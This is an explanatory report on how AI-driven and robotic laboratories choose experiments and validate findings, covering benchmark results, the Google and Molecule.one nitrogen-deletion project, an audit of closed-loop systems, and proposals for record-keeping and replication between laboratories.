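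NewtonBench is a set of simulated systems with altered physical laws. LLM-AutoSciLab, which chooses its own experiments, found the right form of the law in 67.6% of the benchmark's tasks, using GPT-4o-mini as the larger model. PySR, a symbolic regression program working from a fixed dataset, found it in 24.1%. Their rates of numerically accurate answers were much closer, at 81.5% and 74.5%, so choosing experiments seems to have helped with the mechanism more than with prediction. Removing LLM-AutoSciLab's method of choosing experiments also lowered performance considerably. This is better evidence that the method helps than the comparison with PySR, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

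The results for enzyme reactions are less convincing. LLM-AutoSciLab found 35.1% of the rate laws, against 31.6% for Bayesian experimental design, a method related to Box and Hill's. But the percentages appear to be based on 57 tasks for LLM-AutoSciLab, 21 of them hard, and only 38 for Bayesian experimental design, three of them hard. On the easy and medium tasks alone, they imply success rates of about 31% for LLM-AutoSciLab and 34% for Bayesian experimental design. The claimed savings in experiments are also uncertain. Kabra and colleagues say in one place that the best competing method on NewtonBench needs about three times as many experiments to match LLM-AutoSciLab, and in another that it falls short even with five times as many.

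All these experiments were simulated, and the set-up that Kabra and colleagues describe returns exact values. Without noise, even a tiny difference between two laws' predictions can be enough to choose between them. Researchers in a real laboratory would have to compare each difference with their measurement error, as Hunter and Reiner's criterion does.

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, included noise and tested the choice of experiments more directly. They simulated 200 catalytic reactions, each with one of 20 possible mechanisms. An agent could do five experiments. In each, it set the starting amounts of substrate, product and catalyst, and the simulator returned noisy concentrations at six time points. Separate software fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data and reported to the agent how well each one fitted. A run succeeded if the true mechanism fitted best at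 the end, so success depended on the agent's choice of experiments, not its skill at fitting.

Of ten language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All three beat a fixed set of evenly spread experiments and a version of Bayesian optimisation aimed at reducing uncertainty about the mechanism. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as the evenly spread experiments, and Qwen3-32B did worse than both baselines. No agent matched a program that simulated every mechanism under each candidate experiment and chose the experiment expected to reduce the entropy most. Although the program had tools the agents lacked, its success suggests that when the rival mechanisms can be written down and simulated, an agent should calculate the best experiment instead of choosing one by reasoning.

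Kuroki and colleagues compare two agents given the same reaction, in which the catalyst has to become active before it works. Both listed the right competing mechanisms. One proposed running the reaction with very little substrate. The reaction should then slow down or stall if substrate helps to activate the catalyst, but keep going if the catalyst activates by itself. The other agent proposed adding product to test whether activation was reversible, but product has no direct role in activation. This agent also didn't say what result to expect under each mechanism.

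Nearly all the models could interpret the fits, and most could say how the rivals differed, but the weaker ones were less good at designing a test and predicting its outcome. Across the ten models, the score for experimental design had a rank correlation of 0.92 with success. Those scores came from other language models, however, and one of two human experts agreed with them only moderately. Explicitly telling agents to go through all the steps raised the scores for their predictions without clearly changing their success rate. The changes in success rate ranged from a loss of 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.5, all small enough to be due to chance.

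The agents also had an advantage because the true mechanism was always on the list. Researchers in a physical laboratory have to consider that it may be missing. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a robotic laboratory for lithium compounds in which one agent watches for unexpected results and proposes hypotheses and experiments to explain them. Its hypotheses can add a missing mechanism to the list, but a new experiment tests that mechanism only if the older explanations predict a different result.

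### When no available experiment separates the rivals

Even the best available experiment may not distinguish between competing models. *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* describes a rule for when to stop searching for one that does. The search ends if the largest value of the criterion falls below a threshold, because the differences between the models' predictions are then too small compared with the noise.

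Suppose the chemist's equipment can reach only concentrations from 0.5 to 2. The saturating law, with its constants adjusted, stays within 3% of the square-root law over that range. If each reading has a 5% error, the chemist would need about 26 well-placed readings to separate the laws by three standard deviations. Even those would fail to separate them if the concentrations were unreliable, because a 6% error in concentration changes the rate by about 3%. When two mechanisms lead to the same equation, as with the dissolved enzyme and the solid catalyst, only another kind of experiment, such as filtering the liquid, can tell them apart.

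The researcher then has to reword the claim to fit the evidence. Li treats a scientific claim as a hypothesis with a strength, a boundary and a modal status, which is whether the claim is that something is so or only that it may be. A researcher who can't get more evidence can adjust any of the three. Take the claim "The reaction works by splitting molecules in half." A weaker version is "The rate rises less than in proportion to concentration." Adding "between c = 0.5 and c = 2" narrows the boundary, and "The molecules may split in half" changes the modal status.

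Li also recommends stating which stronger claim the evidence does not support. The chemist could write: "Between c = 0.5 and c = 2, the rate follows the square root of concentration to within 5%. Either splitting of the molecules or a catalyst with a limited number of sites would explain this, and these data do not distinguish the two. Adding a measurement at c = 10 could." Anyone with better equipment would then know which experiment to do next.

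## Checks in working autonomous laboratories

One chemist can easily make an extra measurement at c = 10, but an autonomous laboratory with 100,000 proposals can't give each of them its best test. It therefore runs checks that need few resources on all of them and saves resource-intensive checks for the proposals that pass.

### Ordering checks by cost

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 proposed crystals, of which only 200, the true candidates, would form the predicted structure when made in a furnace. The first check is a constraint that the usual charges of the ions must be able to add up to zero. A surrogate model then estimates the stability of each remaining crystal, and DFT recalculates it for those that pass. A robot makes the crystals that are left and gives each a quick X-ray scan. Finally, chemists make a larger sample of each crystal that passes and examine it with neutrons and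 an electron microscope. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | Cost per candidate | Share of true / false candidates passed | Candidates tested | True left | False left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge constraint | $0.0001 | 95% / 40% | 100,000 | 190 | 39,920 | $10 |
| Surrogate | $0.01 | 90% / 5% | 40,110 | 171 | 1,996 | $401 |
| DFT | $5 | 90% / 20% | 2,167 | 154 | 399 | $10,835 |
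| Synthesis and quick scan | $200 | 90% / 10% | 553 | 139 | 40 | $110,600 |
| Decisive measurement | $2,000 | 98% / 1% | 179 | 136 | 0 | $358,000 |

The laboratory spends about $480,000, 98% of it on the last two checks, and finds 136 of the 200 true candidates. The surrogate was trained on DFT results, so the false candidates that reach DFT are often ones that both get wrong. As a result, DFT passes a larger share of the false candidates it checks than the surrogate does.

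Skipping DFT would save $10,835, but all 2,167 candidates would then go to the robot and about 354 to the decisive measurement, raising the total cost to $1.14 million. The laboratory would also find 15 more true candidates at an extra cost of about $44,000 each, so skipping DFT is worthwhile only if a discovery is worth more than that.

The cheapest check does not always belong first. Suppose check A costs a and passes a share p of all candidates, and check B costs b and passes a share q. Running A first costs a + pb per candidate, and running B first costs b + qa. A should go first if

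a / (1 − p) < b / (1 − q)

The check with the lower cost per rejected candidate should go first. If check A costs $5 and rejects half the candidates, and check B costs $8 and rejects 90%, running B first costs an average of $8.50 per candidate, compared with $9 for running A first. This rule assumes that each check rejects the same share of candidates wherever it comes in the sequence, which is not true of checks that share errors.

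True candidates lost at an early stage are hard to notice. The surrogate rejects 37,943 crystals, and only 19 of them, about one in 2,000, are true candidates. Retesting 100 random rejects would probably find none of them. A better test is to run the surrogate on a few hundred known materials that were not in its training data and count how many it rejects.

### Why slow validation limits the loop

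If the robot makes and scans one sample an hour, it finishes all 553 in 23 days. If the decisive measurement takes a day per sample, measuring the 179 samples that pass the scan takes 179 days. Almost eight samples pass each day but only one is measured, so about 156 are still waiting when the robot finishes.

A proposer that works twice as fast would only lengthen the queue. A second decisive instrument would halve the time, and a quick scan with no false passes would cut it to 139 days. The laboratory could let the proposer learn from the quick scans without waiting for the decisive instrument, but 40 of the 179 passes, or 22%, would be false.

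Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about the whole field in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap that Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in July. They write, "Producing a candidate discovery is no longer the hard part. Verifying it is."

The slow step may also be a person working out why an experiment failed. Molecule.one, which runs a robotic chemistry laboratory controlled by its AI platform, Maria, claims in *Research Partnerships* that it can carry out 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, the 487 experiments in the three main rounds of its recent project with Google would take about seven hours, but the project took a month.

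### The Google and Molecule.one project

The project began on 2 October 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, the researchers combined Maria with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and asked the pair to choose a research topic. Their guidance was to look for valuable new reagents that make new reactions possible, and to carry out the whole procedure in one vessel to keep costs down.

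Within three days the system had produced a detailed plan to remove a single nitrogen atom from the middle of a molecule and join the two carbon atoms on either side. Chemists call this kind of change skeletal editing. The product would contain two common building blocks linked by a carbon–carbon bond, a structure found in many drugs.

The basic reaction already existed. Chemistry World describes how the chemist Levin and his group in Chicago developed a reagent that acts on secondary amines, molecules in which a nitrogen atom sits between two carbon groups. The amine appears to turn into an unstable intermediate that gives off nitrogen gas. This leaves two fragments, each with an unpaired electron, called radicals, which quickly join. At least one fragment needs a stabilising group, or other reactions take over.

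On 12 October, Maria spent 30 minutes planning 384 experiments, each with two starting compounds. Chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots started two days later. Maria finished analysing the data after another six days, and the results were poor. The robots had made some promising intermediates, but the nitrogen was still in place.

At this point, the failure could have been due to the proposed reaction, the conditions or a mistake by the robots. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen. The one experiment that had worked did not contain this pair, so it served as an accidental control, showing that the reaction could succeed without it.

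The same fault affected nearly all 384 experiments, so varying the other conditions could not help, and together they tested the idea little better than one experiment would have. A small pilot might have caught the fault. Ten ingredients, for example, form 45 possible pairs, and each pair could be mixed in its own well. This would miss reactions that need a third ingredient, but it would use far fewer wells than a whole lost round.

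The chemists ran some validation experiments themselves before the next automated round. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, they prepared this round with Gemini and Maria. They replaced the problematic ingredient and changed other conditions, and 37 of the 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, the robots ran seven reactions by the one-vessel procedure, and six gave the intended product.

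The improvement from 1 in 384 to 37 in 96 is far too large to be luck. The replacement ingredient is the obvious explanation, though other conditions changed at the same time. The rise from 39% to 86% in the last round is less informative, because six successes in seven attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to 99.6%. That rate also applies only to compounds like the seven tested.

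By 1 November the researchers had concluded that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds, and they later released a preprint. They also reported that the AI had misread some of the papers it cited.

### What the results establish

A mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules, can quickly check a reaction like this. Dibenzylamine, a simple secondary amine, has a mass of 197 units. Removing the nitrogen and its hydrogen takes away 15, so the product should weigh 182. If the instrument detects only 197, the reaction has failed.

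A reading of 182 fits at least two molecules. The expected product, bibenzyl, has two linked carbon atoms with a ring at each end, while 1,1-diphenylethane has the same atoms but carries both rings on one carbon. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which detects how the atoms in a molecule are connected, distinguishes them easily. The mass spectrometer can also fail to detect the product of a successful reaction, because a common method of charging molecules for the instrument works well on amines but poorly on products like bibenzyl.

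For this reason, Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool gave its mobile robots access to both kinds of instrument. Cooper says in Chemistry World's *AI robots work together to perform autonomous synthesis and analysis* (2024) that it is easy to get false positives and false negatives with only one. The group's earlier robot used only gas chromatography. The newer system used the combined readings to decide whether to repeat a reaction, scale it up or change it, but people still had to interpret complex cases.

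The mechanism would need a separate test even if the product were confirmed. If the two radicals join before they can drift apart, a mixture of two amines, one with two A groups and one with two B groups, should give A–A and B–B but hardly any A–B. A substantial amount of A–B would show that fragments from different molecules had met. None of the success counts from the Google project tests whether the radicals join this way.

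A compound's absence from commercial catalogues is weak evidence that the reaction used to make it is new. The researchers made 52 compounds, and Inc. Russia reports that 39 of them had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, which *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* identifies as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. In *C–C Coupling through Nitrogen Deletion*, Holovach, Melnykov and colleagues (2023) had already joined aldehydes to amines and then removed the nitrogen, making a library of 25 compounds. They estimated that their method could produce almost 600,000 compounds, few of which appeared in existing databases.

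The Google process seems to follow a similar route, so its clearest advances are probably practical. It combines the steps in one vessel, and Inc. Russia says its reagent costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. Nobody has yet shown how well the process works on an industrial scale.

### Comparison with earlier systems

Molecule.one had worked on a different reaction with OpenAI earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes how GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant to Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-based reaction that joins parts of drug molecules. Maria ran 10,080 small reactions over two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding over 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%.

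These reactions used only microlitres of liquid, and yields at that scale can differ from those in ordinary glassware. Chemists therefore repeated the reaction by hand for 14 pairs of ingredients. The oxidant raised the yield for 11 of them and more than doubled it for eight. If the oxidant made no difference, 11 or more of the 14 would improve only about 3% of the time. This check is useful because a fault peculiar to Maria's tiny wells would be unlikely to affect the larger reactions in the same way. However, the same collaboration ran it, and the chemists chose the pairs.

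| System | Claim | Check | Problem it revealed | Where people stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Molecule.one | A one-vessel reaction removes nitrogen | Robotic screening, then chemists' own analysis | Two incompatible ingredients | Changed the plan, diagnosed the failure, ran validation experiments |
| OpenAI and Molecule.one | An oxidant improves yields | 10,080 small reactions, then larger ones by hand | No improvement in 3 of 14 pairs | Wrote prompts, corrected procedures, repeated reactions, wrote the paper |
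| A-Lab | A powder contains the target compound | X-ray diffraction, then manual reanalysis | Four inconclusive identifications | Reanalysed the diffraction patterns |

In all three projects, automated equipment produced the evidence and people found or confirmed the most important problems with it. The OpenAI project also relied on people to check its claim of novelty. Molecule.one searched the literature with standard tools, and four outside chemists reviewed the claim.

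In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues knew of no system that had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it experimentally without human help. The systems that reasoned most independently left the experiments to people. Others made materials with the most independence, but the novelty of their results was disputed. The systems that completed the whole cycle alone did so only on computers. The Google project came later and gets closer, because the AI chose the topic and robots did much of the laboratory work, but chemists still had to explain why the first round had failed.

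### Checks on the protocol and on the finding

A *protocol check* tests whether the instructions describe the intended experiment and whether the equipment carried them out, but not whether the conclusion is true.

AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, mainly turns a scientist's goal into a protocol for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats, stirs and filters battery materials. According to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*, a scientist and an engineer can otherwise spend weeks on this translation. AutoLabs divides the work among several AI agents under a supervisor. Its developers tested it on five experiments of increasing complexity, with more chemicals, constraints and arithmetic in the harder ones.

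Arithmetic can catch many errors in translating a scientist's request into robot instructions before the robot moves. Suppose a scientist asks for 5 millilitres of a salt solution at 0.2 moles per litre, which contains 1 millimole of salt. The stock solution has 1 mole per litre, so the robot should add 1 millilitre of stock and 4 of solvent. If the instructions say 0.2 millilitres of stock, the sample will contain only a fifth of the salt. The robot could follow these instructions perfectly, so a log of its movements would show no fault.

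If the scientist claims that the solution makes a battery last longer, somebody has to test batteries with and without it, even if the instructions are correct. A mistake in the protocol doesn't necessarily make a measurement false. A battery with the wrong electrolyte might really last longer, but nobody could reproduce it from the written recipe.

In the Google project's first round, the robots could carry out the plan, but two of its ingredients were incompatible. A protocol check therefore needs chemical knowledge as well as a list of what the equipment can do.

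### An audit of closed loops

Ding and colleagues examined how often AI research systems had outside support for their results. They selected 35 works from 125 candidates and coded the full text of 26. Of these, 24 described runnable systems, nine of them closed-loop, and the other two were studies or position papers.

Seven of the nine systems relied on what Ding and colleagues call mechanical re-runs, in which the software ran another experiment in response to the last one but nothing outside the system confirmed its claims. The eighth system's developers claimed validation without an external check. The ninth, CAMEO, used real measurements at a synchrotron and predates language-model agents. By the audit's rules, none of the eight newer systems had external validation inside its loop.

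The sample centres on computational research, mostly in AI, and includes only five systems from neighbouring fields for contrast, so it can't show how often robotic laboratories validate their findings. The count may also depend on who coded the systems, because a second coder agreed less often about a system's autonomy than about which files its developers had released.

The figures for released files are therefore more reliable. Of the 24 systems, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A seed fixes a program's random choices, and a trace lists what the program did. Only 38% also reported any method for checking novelty.

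### What a laboratory needs to record

Seeds and traces let someone repeat a computation, but not a physical experiment. To check an experiment's result, an outsider needs to know what happened to the samples as well as what the software did.

The record of an experiment needs the raw data first, because the error may lie in the analysis. The A-Lab's critics could work only from published plots. With the original X-ray counts, another chemist can refit the data using a different background or crystal structure. The record also needs the calibration readings and their dates. If a plate reader drifts between Monday and Friday, a standard measured on both days lets someone correct the readings in between.

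Failed runs can change how a success rate should be read. A reader who saw only the last round of the Google project, in which six of seven reactions worked, would miss an earlier round in which almost every reaction failed. Anyone who wanted to use the reaction would also need the results of that earlier round, because they show which ingredients not to combine.

A laboratory that chooses 14 pairs from a large screen should record how it chose them, preferably before the repeat measurements, because the choice affects how the results can be interpreted. If it picked the 14 with the largest gains, their original scores will tend to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. Repeats of 14 randomly chosen pairs would show how well the reaction performs across the whole screen.

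Software versions should be recorded because an update can change a result even when the sample stays the same. For an AI agent, the record should include the model, its instructions and the tools it could use. Ding and colleagues call prompt and context engineering "the unlogged variable". They also want developers to disclose where people intervened. Otherwise, a reader of the Google results might credit the AI with a diagnosis that chemists made.

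The early robot scientists, including Adam, already stored their hypotheses and the origin of their data in a form that software could read, so other people could trace each claim back to its evidence.

### Standards and replication between laboratories

Ding and colleagues propose a checklist for reviewers that links each disclosure to the kind of failure it would expose and states the minimum acceptable evidence. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues focus on the laboratory's infrastructure. They want software to record the quality and origin of data at the time of measurement, because details are hard to recover later. Their roadmap puts common interfaces and basic verification tools in the first year and links between laboratories in the second.

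Two common interfaces already exist: the Model Context Protocol, which connects an AI agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other, including agents at different institutions. Such interfaces could make it easier to send an experiment to another laboratory, but they would not guarantee that the two laboratories' instruments produce the same results.

Differences between laboratories are one reason to replicate elsewhere instead of repeating a measurement in the same place. Suppose a reaction's yield varies by 2 percentage points between runs in one laboratory, and laboratories differ from each other by 5 points, both expressed as standard deviations. The uncertainty after ten runs in one laboratory is

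√(5² + 2²/10) ≈ 5.0 points

One run in each of two laboratories gives

√[(5² + 2²)/2] ≈ 3.8 points

A chemist learns more from two runs in different laboratories than from ten in the same one, because all ten share that laboratory's bias. The advantage is smaller if the two laboratories use the same equipment and analysis software.

The main objection is cost. In the earlier example, repeating the synthesis, quick scan and decisive measurement for all 136 confirmed crystals would cost about $300,000 at the same prices and raise the total bill by 62%. The second laboratory would also have to give up time on its own instruments. This is especially hard for universities because their budgets are small next to those of the new companies. Periodic Labs, for instance, raised $300 million in its first funding round. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that several of the best-funded companies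 have nevertheless published little peer-reviewed validation.

Keeping the records is cheaper. If each reaction produced 50 megabytes of raw data, a laboratory running 12,000 reactions a week would generate about 31 terabytes a year, which fits on two large hard disks. Describing the data well enough for a stranger to use takes more effort, but software can do much of this if it records the details during the experiment.

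Replicating a random sample would also reduce the cost. Repeating 20 of the 136 crystals would cost $44,000, or 9% of the original bill. If all 20 passed, the laboratory could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of its confirmed crystals would fail the same test. It would not know which ones, so anyone planning to build a battery with a particular crystal should have that crystal replicated too.
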